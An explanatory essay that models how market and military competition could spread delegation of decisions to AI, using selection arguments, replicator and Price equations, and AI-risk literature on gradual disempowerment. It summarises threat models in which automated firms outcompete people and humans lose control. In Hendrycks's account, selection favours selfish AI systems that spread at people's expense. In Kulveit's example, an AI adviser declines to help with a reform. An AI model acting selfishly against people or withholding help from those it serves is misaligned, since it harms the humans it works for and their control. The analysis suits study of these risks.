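# How market and military competition could spread AI delegation whatever leaders believe

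## Selection by results: the idea and its application to AI

Evolutionary economists explain change in an industry much as biologists explain change in a species. Firms differ in how they work, and some ways of working earn more than others. Firms that use the more profitable methods grow, and the rest shrink or close. After a while most of the industry uses those methods, even if no manager ever changed how a firm worked or understood why its methods were profitable.

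Selection here means that a practice becomes more or less common because the organizations that use it grow, shrink, appear or disappear at different rates from the rest. In recent years, several writers on AI risk have applied this idea to the decisions that companies, armed forces and governments hand to AI systems, arguing that organizations which keep people in charge will lose out to those which don't. If they are right, delegation to AI could keep spreading even if warnings about its dangers convinced every leader who heard them. This is a strong claim, and it rests on assumptions that need spelling out.

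### Degrees of delegation

Delegation here means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions without a person approving each one. It comes in degrees. Decisions that could be delegated include how much stock a supermarket chain orders each night and whether a missile battery fires at an approaching object.

| What the AI system does | Supermarket chain | Missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | It forecasts sales, and a buyer works out the order. | It identifies the object on the radar, and an officer decides what to do. |
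| Acts with approval | It writes the order, which goes out once a buyer signs. | It picks the target and readies the missile, which launches when an officer presses a button. |
| Acts subject to veto | The order goes out at midnight unless a buyer cancels it. | The missile launches after a countdown unless an officer stops it. |
| Acts alone | It orders, and buyers look at the monthly totals. | It fires at anything that fits its criteria. |

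By the definition above, delegation starts where the software's order goes out unless somebody cancels it. A delegating organization hands over many decisions in this way, while a cautious organization has people make them. Most organizations do some of each. A grocery chain may let software order milk but have people negotiate with the dairy.

The line drawn in the table is less sharp in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, uses an older distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that drafts the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still give final approval. For example, a buyer who approves four hundred AI-drafted order lines in a morning probably has formal authority but little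 real authority.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a military example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries each build a system to detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people retaliate, under public orders to do so whenever their system reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction starts the same catastrophic war. An organization can therefore seem cautious because it has a person at every step, yet behave much like one that delegates its decisions.

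### Alchian's argument

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) is the classic statement that results rather than motives decide which firms survive. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was attacking the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. When the future is uncertain, every action has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads overlap. One plan might have a higher average profit than another but also a larger chance of a heavy loss. Alchian thought it made no sense to ask which of the two maximizes profit. A manager can prefer one spread to another, but cannot know in advance which plan will earn the most.

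Alchian argues that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers aim at and however they reason. To survive, a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, but it doesn't have to make the largest possible profit. Alchian compares this to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing.

Armen Alchian illustrates selection by results with an example that involves no foresight. Thousands of travelers leave Chicago, each on a road picked at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise when they were merely lucky. If the gasoline is moved to another road, some of the stranded travelers can drive again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no traveler has changed route. An economist who knows where the gasoline is can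 predict the traffic without knowing why the travelers chose their roads, provided that someone took the right one.

One of Alchian's examples is relevant to AI. Suppose real wages rise, and every businessman a researcher asks says truthfully that he does not adjust his labor force. Firms that happen to use less labor for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the others, so they are more likely to survive. As some high-cost firms close, the average ratio of labor to capital among the remaining firms falls. Alchian concluded that questionnaires of this kind cannot settle whether wages affect how much labor an industry uses. His prediction concerns the whole set of firms, and it can hold even if no single firm changes.

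Selection by results applies to AI with little change. Suppose the price of competent machine decisions falls, but a survey finds that no chief executive intends to delegate more than now. Average delegation can still rise if some firms already delegate more than others and delegating lowers their costs. If all firms delegate equally, there is no variation between them for selection to act on, and if delegating raises costs, average delegation falls.

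Alchian then added foresight to his account. Managers who cannot tell what will be profitable tend to copy firms that have visibly succeeded, partly because copying spares them a decision for which others might blame them. They copy imperfectly, and a flawed copy sometimes works better than the original, so a firm can innovate without meaning to. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Imitation can spread a practice faster than the growth of the firms already using it would, but it depends on managers' choices, and a manager who has resolved not to delegate to AI won't copy a rival that does, however well the rival performs.

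Alchian also distinguished the chance that somebody tries a practice from the chance that whoever tries it survives. How common the practice becomes depends on both. The rest of the argument about AI relies on this distinction, because warnings affect whether a practice is tried, while competition affects whether those who try it survive. Alchian saw no strong reason to assume that a practice with good prospects of survival is also one that people are likely to try.

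Survival is still not good evidence of merit in any particular case. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen. An old firm may also have survived by luck. Luck may likewise explain why a company that delegates to AI has done well for a few years, and ruling that out requires knowing how many such companies started.

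Selection by results also doesn't necessarily favor bold firms. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, use Alchian to suggest that conservatism and bureaucracy may help profitable firms by restraining the biases of the people inside them. They take the persistence of these traits as strong evidence that the traits help. That inference should be discounted somewhat because firms can also survive by luck, as the coin-tossers do. With AI, slow human approval might likewise help some organizations survive.

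The comparison with biology probably matters less than it seems. Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, traces Alchian's doubts about standard analysis to his work on military systems at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Levallois finds that Alchian's argument is statistical and follows the logic of statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. The argument needs a varied population and something that filters it, but not genes or offspring, so it can apply to firms even though they don't breed.

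*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which selection by results worked on participants that could not have had a motive to suit their market. Groups of twenty AI agents did arithmetic for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model gets before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a short chunk of text) that the agent wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that used reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. Nobody told the agents the payment rule, and they had no feedback or memory.

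Average accuracy began at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% in the market that charged for mistakes and fell to 10% in the market that charged for words. In a third condition, with agents removed at random, accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%, a change that the researchers could not distinguish from chance over ten runs. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore come from the way the copying reworded the prompts, so the fall to 10% is more trustworthy than the size of the rise. The result is convincing evidence that selection can transform a population without any of its members trying to change it. It doesn't show how fast this would happen among real companies, because in the market that charged for words, about two agents in twenty went bankrupt every round and copies of the winners replaced them at once.

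### Two routes to the same outcome

Delegation to AI may become widespread through incentives or selection, even if a leader believes it is dangerous.

On the incentive route, the leader delegates despite believing the warnings about it. A chief executive who thinks AI-run purchasing is a hazard to the economy may reluctantly adopt it because she expects competitors to do so and undercut her. A general who fears a faster enemy may hand over the launch decision for the same reason. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of firms replacing workers with AI, describes this bind: "No firm can afford to be the one that holds back."

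Selection can spread AI delegation even if a leader who refuses to delegate never changes his mind. If delegation is in fact more profitable, his prices stay higher than his rival's, and he loses customers and then lenders. People still make the decisions at his company, but the company has less and less influence over its industry. Alternatively, his board loses patience and appoints someone who will delegate. Armies that hold back may disappear faster than companies, because an enemy can destroy or absorb them.

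Both routes can operate at once in the same industry, which is one reason people confuse them. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of how firms combine human and machine work, includes a similar pair of cases. In one, each firm gradually reduces the human share of its work as AI improves. In the other, the economy already has human-only and machine-only firms, and a change in what AI can do may abruptly wipe out the human-only firms. The model compares one equilibrium with another, so it does not cover how long the replacement takes or what the managers of the human-only firms thought about it.

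Different things would stop each route. Leaders who delegate only because they fear their rivals would hold back if they could trust those rivals to do the same. But that trust would not stop a rival who never shared their worry. The discussion from here on covers the selection route, partly because it is the route that would continue, if any did, even after every leader was persuaded of the risks.

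### What writers on AI have claimed

The best-known application to AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems will meet all three, so the most influential ones will tend to be selfish, meaning that they will spread at the expense of people, whether or not they have intentions.

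In Hendrycks's account, selection acts mainly on AI systems, as companies and armed forces buy the most effective ones. His claim about organizations is part of a scenario he labels speculative. In it, people check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then assigns the system vaguer goals and gives it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. If the systems are very good at these tasks, companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". That prediction depends heavily on the systems' skill, which Hendrycks supports with a general argument that machines will come to outperform people at nearly everything. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and so block the selection.

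In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection without being blind, because people with foresight do much of the choosing. Airlines, for example, competed under strict regulation for passengers who cared about safety, and flying became safer. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and is so opaque, but they don't think this makes selection blind. They are arguing against the idea that AI systems will turn out selfish, but the point applies equally to organizations. Which firms grow depends on their selection environment (customers, investors, laws, buyers and enemies), and some environments may penalize delegation to AI.

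Selection among AI systems is different from selection among the organizations that use them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), for instance, models competition among lineages of AI systems and finds that selection can favor systems that help people, provided that people preferentially restore the helpful ones after breakdowns. That result concerns how AI systems will behave. The claim about organizations does not assume that AI systems are selfish, because an organization whose AI is perfectly obedient could still outgrow a cautious rival.

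Critch comes closer to the organizational claim. He describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which keep moving toward the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one walker is distracted, and it hardly matters who is in front. In his worrying example, the "Production Web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't "begin to fall behind". The automated companies trade more and more with one another until people can no longer steer them or, eventually, survive. Critch tells several versions of this story, varying whether engineering or management is automated first and whether the automated companies abandon banks run by people or the banks automate themselves.

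Critch argues that competitive pressure leads to the same outcome either way. He infers that changing one company or one AI system may not be enough, and that people should also try to reduce the pressure itself. His stories are thin evidence, since he supports them mainly by saying that readers will find their market forces easy to imagine. A bank that automates itself and a bank that loses its customers to an automated one look alike in the end, but leaders who heed a warning can prevent only the first by their own choice. In every version, many companies also adopt the software willingly at first.

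*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the idea most directly. It says that decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is a step in the paper's main argument, which is that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they needed people's work and cooperation, and that this will weaken as AI replaces both.

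The sentence is in the executive summary, and the body of the paper is more careful. There, companies that keep strict human oversight would "likely" be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially" to the point of becoming uncompetitive, and countries that rely on people for defense or regulation "might" fall behind. The reasons are sensible. AI can work without fatigue, firms can copy it for the cost of computing, and for now it carries few of the legal costs of an employee. But Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the size of the disadvantage or say how long "eventually" is, so the sentence would be consistent with the cautious being displaced in five years or in two centuries.

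They raise the objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because the companies that gain from AI would spend some of their new wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. This is a reason to doubt that coordination would hold, but it depends on some companies having already grown rich by delegating.

### If the warnings worked

A thought experiment can separate the effects of selection from those of weak resolve or bad information. The question is whether delegation to AI would still spread if every leader in business, government and the armed forces received honest warnings about it and heeded them. Heeding a warning here means both believing it and not delegating. This rules out the incentive route, in which an executive believes the warning but delegates anyway for fear of her rivals. It also rules out imitation, since a leader who heeds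 the warning does not copy a rival who delegates.

Selection cannot spread AI delegation if no organization delegates and none ever will, because there is no variation for it to act on. In Alchian's example, this would mean that every traveler stayed off the road with gasoline. But that condition fails if a single company was already delegating and didn't stop, or if next year a newcomer who never heard the warnings founds one that delegates. Such a company might remain marginal for decades or take over an industry, depending on how much faster it grows than its competitors.

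## The arithmetic of selection: how fast a practice spreads when no one changes their mind

Suppose that no leader ever changes policy, so the delegating share of the economy can rise only because delegating companies grow faster than cautious ones. How long a lone delegating company stays marginal then depends mostly on the growth gap, usually written s, which is the yearly growth rate of delegating companies minus that of cautious ones. If delegating companies grow 13% a year and cautious ones 3%, s is 0.10.

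### Growth gaps and waiting times

Let p be the share of the economy that delegating organizations hold, measured by sales, for example. If both types grow at steady rates, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p\,(1-p)$$

This is the replicator equation for two types. The general version comes from Taylor and Jonker (1978), *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, a paper about animal conflict. They assumed that each animal uses one strategy all its life and that its offspring use the same one, which fits a company whose leaders never reconsider. A strategy's share then grows at its users' growth rate minus the population average. While delegation is rare, the average is close to the cautious companies' rate, and delegating companies outgrow it by nearly s. As delegation spreads, the average approaches the delegating companies' own rate and their lead shrinks,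 which is why the equation contains the factor 1 − p.

The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the delegating share divided by the cautious share. A 1% share is odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% share is even odds. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, a study of competing cell lines, gives the solution for two populations that grow exponentially without affecting each other:

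$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + s\,t$$

Here p₀ is the starting share and t is the number of years. The left side, the log-odds, rises by s every year, whatever the share is. Going from 1% to 50% raises the log-odds by about 4.6, so it takes 4.6/s years.

| Growth gap s | From 0.01% to 50% | From 1% to 50% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 460 years | 230 years | 220 years |
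| 0.10 | 92 years | 46 years | 44 years |
| 0.50 | 18 years | 9 years | 9 years |

The table takes the gap as given, and whether delegating organizations really do grow faster is a matter for evidence.

A practice that spreads this way is too rare to notice for much of the time it is spreading. In lecture notes on population genetics, Barton (2016) works out a case in which a gene with a 1% advantage starts at one copy in 100,000. The gene takes over a thousand generations to become common, but the stage at which both types are common is much shorter. With delegation, a gap of 0.10 and a starting share of 0.01%, the share would take 46 years to reach 1%, so someone looking at the statistics in year 40 might reasonably conclude that the practice wasn't spreading.

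The starting share matters less than one might expect. If warnings persuaded 99 of every 100 delegating companies to stop, the delegating share would fall from 1% to 0.01%. With a gap of 0.10, this would postpone the halfway point from 46 years to 92. Halving the gap to 0.05 without persuading anyone would cause the same delay. Even persuasion that successful would only delay the spread, unless it reached every delegating company.

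The speed of change depends on the difference between two growth rates, and Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticizes biologists who divide one rate by the other. A company that grows "twice as fast" as its rivals may be growing at 2% against 1%, and would then take over 450 years to go from 1% of the economy to half. At 10% against 5%, it would take a little less than a century. Growth measured in yearly steps also needs a small correction. If delegating firms grow 20% in a year and cautious ones 5%, the odds rise by a factor of 1.20/1.05, or 1.143. The logarithm of that is 0.134, so s is slightly smaller than the 0.15 that subtraction would give.

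Taylor and Jonker's equation can also describe imitation, so a rise in AI adoption is weak evidence of selection without data on whether the firms already using AI grew or others started using it.

### Costs that end and costs that don't

Caution can cost a company in two ways, with very different consequences. In the log-odds formula, a one-time cost changes the starting term, while a cost that slows the company's growth every year changes s.

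Suppose cautious companies hold half of an industry and would otherwise grow as fast as the rest. They spend a year having people vet a new system, or pay for a control room, and end up 10% smaller than they would have been. Their share falls from 50% to 47.4%. After that, both groups grow at the same rate, so the share stays at 47.4%.

Suppose instead that caution lowers annual growth by one percentage point, perhaps because somebody has to be paid to approve each order and customers have to wait for it. After ten years this has done about as much damage as the one-off loss, but the cautious share keeps falling, to 27% after a century and 12% after two, and continues toward zero. A small continuing loss of growth, which managers may barely notice in any given year, can therefore do more harm in the long run than a large one-time expense that everyone complains about.

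A delay can be a one-time or a continuing disadvantage. If cautious hospitals adopt one scheduling system two years late and then run it as well as anyone, they fall behind once. If they adopt every new system two years late, and each system matters for growth, the disadvantage probably continues. The same goes for a safety review that a company must repeat whenever its software changes.

A company can still grow while its share of the economy shrinks. A cautious company that grows 3% a year while others grow 4% will be larger in a century than it is now, though it will make up less of the economy. Whether this counts as losing depends on what its leaders wanted from its size, and its workers and customers might be content.

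### When the gap itself changes

The waiting times assume that s, the gap in growth rates, stays the same for decades. Chevin describes two ways it could change. One is that the gap can depend on how full the environment is. If two types of microbe have the same maximum population, the faster-growing one gains while there is room, but the gap falls to zero as the population nears its limit. Similarly, in a new market, delegating insurers might sign up customers faster than cautious ones until everybody is insured. After that, the gap survives only if delegating insurers can also take customers from cautious ones.

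The gap between delegating and cautious firms can also depend on how common each type is. The first firms to automate pricing may profit by undercutting slower rivals, while later ones may mostly undercut each other. If the gap falls steadily and reaches zero when delegating firms hold 60% of the industry, their share settles there and cautious firms keep the other 40%.

The opposite pattern is more worrying. AI purchasing systems might work poorly when suppliers are people and very well when suppliers use AI too. Delegating firms would then lose market share while they were rare and gain it once they were common. Critch's automated companies, which trade more and more with one another, could follow this pattern. A temporary push, such as a subsidy, might make delegation common enough to keep spreading without help. Economists call an advantage that grows with scale "increasing returns".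 *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) analyzes how different kinds of increasing returns alter selection among competing firms.

### The Price equation

The replicator equation for two types puts every organization in one of two groups, but delegation comes in degrees. An equation from Price (1970) lets each firm have its own level of delegation. George Price wrote it for genes but pointed out that it covers other kinds of selection. His example was a course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the students who finish have a higher average IQ than those who entered, and the equation gives the difference.

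In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives, it reads

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here z is the share of a firm's decisions that it delegates to AI, and z̄ is the industry average, with large firms counting for more. Andersen explains in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* that a firm's w is one plus its growth rate, so a firm that grows 20% has a w of 1.20. The average of w is w̄.

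The covariance term, Cov(w,z), represents selection. It is positive if firms that delegate more also tend to grow more, and zero if delegation and growth are unrelated. Andersen writes it as the extra growth that goes with each extra unit of delegation, multiplied by the variance of delegation, which measures how much firms differ in how much they delegate.

The other term covers what happens inside firms. Δz is the change in a firm's own delegation over the year, and E averages these changes across firms, weighting each firm by its growth. The term falls when a leader heeds a warning and rises when a leader copies a delegating rival. It also includes changes that no leader ordered, for example when clerks stop reading what they approve. Economists split productivity growth between and within firms in a similar way, and Holm (2014), in *Productivity growth and economic selection*, argues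 that Price's version handles groups inside groups more coherently.

### A hundred firms

Suppose an industry has 100 firms of equal size. Ten of them delegate 80% of their decisions and the other ninety delegate 20%, so the average is 26%. Over the next year the ten grow 20% and the ninety grow 5%, so the average growth factor, w̄, is 1.065.

The covariance is 0.0081, the product of the two groups' shares (0.1 × 0.9), their difference in growth (0.15) and their difference in delegation (0.6). Dividing by w̄ gives 0.0076, so selection alone raises average delegation from 26% to about 26.8%, although every firm delegates as much as before.

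Now suppose every leader hears a warning and cuts delegation by one point, to 79% in ten firms and 19% in the rest. The within-firm term is then minus one point, which more than offsets selection that year, so average delegation falls to about 25.8%.

If the leaders repeat the cut every year, and the two growth rates stay the same, they eventually lose.

| Year | Share of industry held by the ten delegating firms | Average delegation, no cuts | Average delegation, one-point cut every year |
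|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 28.5% | 25.5% |
| 7 | 22.1% | 33.2% | 26.2% |
| 15 | 45.2% | 47.1% | 32.1% |

The industry average falls for three years, then rises, and by year seven it is higher than at the start. By year fifteen, the ten firms delegate 65% of their decisions and the other ninety delegate only 5%. Every leader has cut delegation fifteen times by then, but the industry still delegates more than it did before the leaders were warned.

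The reason is that the selection term contains the product p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when delegating firms hold a tenth of the industry and 0.25 when they hold half. Near equal shares, selection adds about two points a year, so a one-point cut offsets only half of it. The term shrinks again later because fewer cautious firms are left to displace. When delegating firms hold 90%, selection adds about 0.7 points a year and a one-point cut is enough again, but by then firms that delegate heavily make most of the industry's decisions.

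The example may make the leaders' task look somewhat harder than it is. If cutting delegation also slowed the ten firms' growth, the gap in growth rates would narrow and selection would weaken as well. The Price equation cannot show whether this would happen. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity, true by definition of its terms, and predicts nothing on its own. Critics have called it as empty as a footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent, and Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know. Frank accepts that the equation alone lacks the information to follow a population through repeated rounds of selection. The fifteen-year table therefore assumes constant growth rates, and its later rows are only as reliable as that assumption.

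The covariance also doesn't show why delegating firms grow. They might be younger or have better managers, and delegation would rise along with whatever caused their growth. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe warn that models with a single trait break down when several characteristics interact in this way. The cause may not matter much for the total amount of delegation, which rises either way. It matters a great deal for a cautious firm, because if better management is the cause, the firm could match its rivals' growth by hiring better managers while keeping people in charge.

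Selection can also happen inside a firm. The hundred firms could be a hundred teams in one company, with budgets that grow according to their results. Average delegation would then rise from 26% to 26.8% in a year even if no team changed its methods and the chief executive never approved any new use of AI. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to selection within an organization, with separate terms for selection among people and among AI agents. A chief executive who wants to heed a warning would therefore have to watch team budgets as well as AI policy.

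If one of the 100 firms kept delegating 80% of its decisions and grew 20% a year, while the other 99 stopped delegating altogether and grew 5% a year, that one firm would be half the industry after about 34 years. It would have to grow roughly 530-fold, while each of the others grew about fivefold. This assumes that it has no lasting setback and that no regulator breaks it up.

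## If every leader heeded the warning: where delegating organizations would come from

The firm that grew to half its industry was already delegating at the start. If its leader had refused to delegate, like the other ninety-nine, the delegating share would have stayed at zero, however large the growth gap. Warnings affect the first of Alchian's two chances, the chance that somebody tries a practice. So the claim about selection depends on whether anybody would still try delegation if every leader heeded the warning.

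Alchian thought selection needed only slight differences between firms, and he expected ordinary industries to have them. He also saw much evidence that a practice's chance of being tried is related to its chance of surviving. This is a problem for anyone hoping to stop delegation with warnings. The more a company could gain by delegating, the more people would want to try it, so leaders would probably find the warning hardest to heed where selection would most reward ignoring it.

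### Founders and successors

If every current leader heeded the warning, new companies would be an obvious source of delegation. Someone who thinks automated claims handling is dangerous probably won't start an insurer built on it, so the founders of such insurers will mostly be people who never heard the warning or weren't convinced by it. Persuading 99 of every 100 would-be founders would sharply cut the number of delegating start-ups, but the remaining founder could still start one.

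An existing organization can start delegating when its leader is replaced, even if nobody founds a new one. Suppose leaders stay ten years on average, and one successor in a hundred rejects the warning. Each organization then has roughly a 0.1% chance a year of passing to a leader who delegates, even if no leader changes their mind. The chance is higher if the directors want faster growth and look for a candidate who disagrees with the outgoing chief executive. Directors who took the warning seriously would look for a candidate who accepts it, so the chance depends heavily on whether "every leader" includes the people who appoint leaders.

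New founders and successors could therefore delegate without contradicting the premise if it covers only today's leaders, but not if it covers everyone who will ever lead an organization. The broader premise requires each new generation of leaders to heed the warning, which is a much stronger assumption than that the people now in charge do.

### Where leaders draw the line

Leaders can all believe the same warning and still run their organizations differently. One hospital director may think that "don't let AI make medical decisions" covers the order in which doctors see patients, while another thinks it covers only diagnosis and treatment. Alchian noted that people's judgments differ even when they have the best available evidence. A warning about AI also can't explicitly cover every case. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on a related idea from the economics of contracts, that nobody can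 specify every contingency in advance. Outcomes therefore depend on who has the right to decide when an unforeseen case comes up.

These differences can exist even if every leader heeds the warning as he understands it, but they are too small for selection to raise delegation much. Suppose half of the hundred firms delegate 4% of their decisions and half delegate 6%. In the original example, 60 points more delegation went with 15 points more growth. At that rate, the two halves differ in growth by half a percentage point a year, and selection raises average delegation by about 0.0025 points in the first year, compared with 0.76 points in the original example. The average also can't go above 6% unless some leaders change where they draw the line.

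### Lines that move

A leader might delegate more in steps that each seem sensible. Suppose he lets software place orders under $500 without approval, and raises the limit by a fifth every year because the software has made no bad mistakes. After twenty years the limit is about $19,000, though he never decided to hand over purchasing.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a careful policy for delegating to AI. An organization keeps adjusting an AI model's authority as it gathers evidence about the model, whereas a more traditional organization would fix the limits beforehand. In principle, the model's authority can shrink as well as grow. Still, a leader who follows such a policy has agreed in advance to delegate more if the evidence is good, and a leader who heeded a warning against delegation itself would not agree to that.

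Steps that are each reasonable can add up to an unreasonable result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, describes how separate transfers of decisions to AI could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change how they use AI. It doesn't treat this as inevitable, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. The purchasing manager, for example, could lower his limit to $500 again, as long as somebody in the company still knows how to place a $19,000 order.

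Staff can also start delegating without asking. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI that is reliable on some tasks and not on others, includes a worker who can either do a task himself, which takes effort, or pass it to AI. Because he weighs his own effort as well as the organization's interests, he always delegates some tasks that the organization would be better off having him do. The paper uses this result to explain what happens after managers order their staff to use AI, not what happens in cautious organizations. But forbidding AI doesn't make the work less tiring, so a clerk in a cautious company has the same reason to use it quietly.

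Errors can also reduce delegation. In the same account, workers delegate too much, quality suffers, people lose trust in the AI, and informal norms develop that confine it to uses that seem safe. That would limit the gradual extension of delegation where mistakes show quickly, such as in a kitchen's food orders, but would have less effect where a mistake takes years to come out.

Whether gradual extension breaks the premise that every leader heeds the warning depends on how strictly we define heeding. If it means not delegating, the leader in the purchasing example stopped heeding the warning when the first order went out without approval, though he may sincerely believe he still heeds it. When staff delegate without a leader's knowledge, the organization delegates even though the leader heeds the warning. Some organizations could therefore delegate even if all leaders agreed not to.

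### Organizations the warning doesn't reach

Some leaders will never hear the warning, or will hear it only from people they distrust. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, Jedlička (2026) expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political regimes, so countries would differ even if all the organizations within each one behaved alike. Leaders who don't heed the warning contradict this section's premise, but in practice they are probably the most likely source of delegating organizations, since it would be extraordinary for leaders in every capital to believe the same warning.

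Selection can act between an organization that the warning never reached and the others only if they compete. A tax office in a closed economy could delegate for decades without taking anything from tax offices elsewhere. Rivals could not so easily ignore an exporter or a hostile army that delegated.

Jedlička's main criticism of writers such as Kulveit and colleagues is that they include feedback that makes the loss of control worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as people organizing against it. If the success of an early delegating company led to boycotts or new laws, the public might shut it down before it had grown much. This would work better within one country than across borders. Jedlička also lists reactance, people's tendency to resist pressure, among the social mechanisms likely to affect the spread of AI. A very insistent warning might provoke a few leaders into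 delegating.

### How often leaders would have to fail

Call it a lapse when an organization delegates although its leaders were meant to refrain. If each of N organizations has the same yearly chance q of a lapse, and lapses are independent, then the chance that none of them lapses in T years is

$$(1-q)^{NT}$$

| Organizations | Yearly chance of a lapse in each | Chance of no lapse in one year | Chance of no lapse in ten years |
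|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% | effectively zero |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 90% | 37% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
| 20 | 1% | 82% | 13% |

If each of 10,000 organizations had a 0.1% chance of lapsing in a given year, about ten would lapse every year, even though each would lapse only about once in a thousand years. For an even chance of ten years without any lapses, each organization's yearly chance would have to be about one in 144,000. With only twenty organizations, one in 290 would be enough. Warnings are therefore far more likely to prevent every lapse among a handful of armed forces or AI developers than among all the world's logistics companies.

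But a lapse in a small group is more serious. If one of twenty equal-sized organizations lapses, 5% of the field is delegating at once, and with a growth gap of 0.10 that share reaches half in about 29 years. If one of 10,000 lapses, the share starts at 0.01% and takes about 92 years to reach half.

Lapses may not be independent either. Leaders who all believe the same warning could all stop believing it after the same event, such as a rival's spectacular success. Lapses would then come less often but in much larger numbers. In the extreme case, 10,000 organizations either all lapse in a given year or all refrain. If the chance that they lapse is 0.1%, the average is still ten lapses a year, but 99.9% of years have none and the rest have 10,000.

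A lapse can also end. A board may notice that its staff have been letting software approve loans, and put a stop to it. Let u be the yearly rate at which cautious organizations lapse, and r the yearly rate at which lapsed organizations go back to having people decide. Adding both to the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p\,(1-p) + u\,(1-p) - r\,p$$

Suppose nobody delegates at the start, the growth gap is 0.10 and u is 0.001. If no lapsed organization ever goes back, delegating organizations hold half the economy after about 46 years. It would take about as long if they had held 1% of the economy at the start and nobody lapsed afterwards. Without a growth gap, lapses would bring their share to only about 4.5% in that time.

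If lapses last a little over three years on average (r = 0.30), the delegating share never gets above about 0.5%, because organizations return to caution faster than the delegating ones outgrow the rest. If lapses last twenty years, the share climbs to about 51% and settles there. So leaders don't need to prevent every lapse if they reverse lapses quickly enough. Roughly, the rate of reversal has to exceed the growth gap, so with a gap of 0.50 they would have less than two years on average to reverse a lapse.

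That works only if someone in charge of the organization still wants to go back. It could work well when clerks use AI quietly or a purchasing limit has gradually risen too high. It does nothing about a founder who never believed the warning or a government that never received it.

### Whether cautious leaders keep their power

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, debated *Gradual Disempowerment* online with Jan Kulveit and David Krueger, who helped write it. They were discussing the loss of all human control, which goes well beyond delegation, but their disagreement depends largely on what happens to leaders who understand the danger.

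Greenblatt assumed that developers had solved single-single alignment, so that an AI system reliably does what one person or organization wants. Leaders could then ask AI advisers where a proposed way of running their organization would lead. If the advisers predicted that people would end up powerless, he argued, leaders would choose something else, because directors, shareholders and politicians want to keep their own power. This requires no agreement between rivals, though he allowed that problems that do require it might be harder. If a minority of organizations went astray, he expected the others to notice and restrain them through the courts, or at worst to lose a portion of the world's resources to them.

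Kulveit doubted that leaders have so much freedom. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers partly serve the institution they nominally run, mostly without noticing, and get status and money in return. He imagined an AI adviser that confirms the danger and recommends a massive reform of government, then declines to help because helping would be illegal. If he is right, a warning could completely convince a leader but have little effect on what the leader's organization does.

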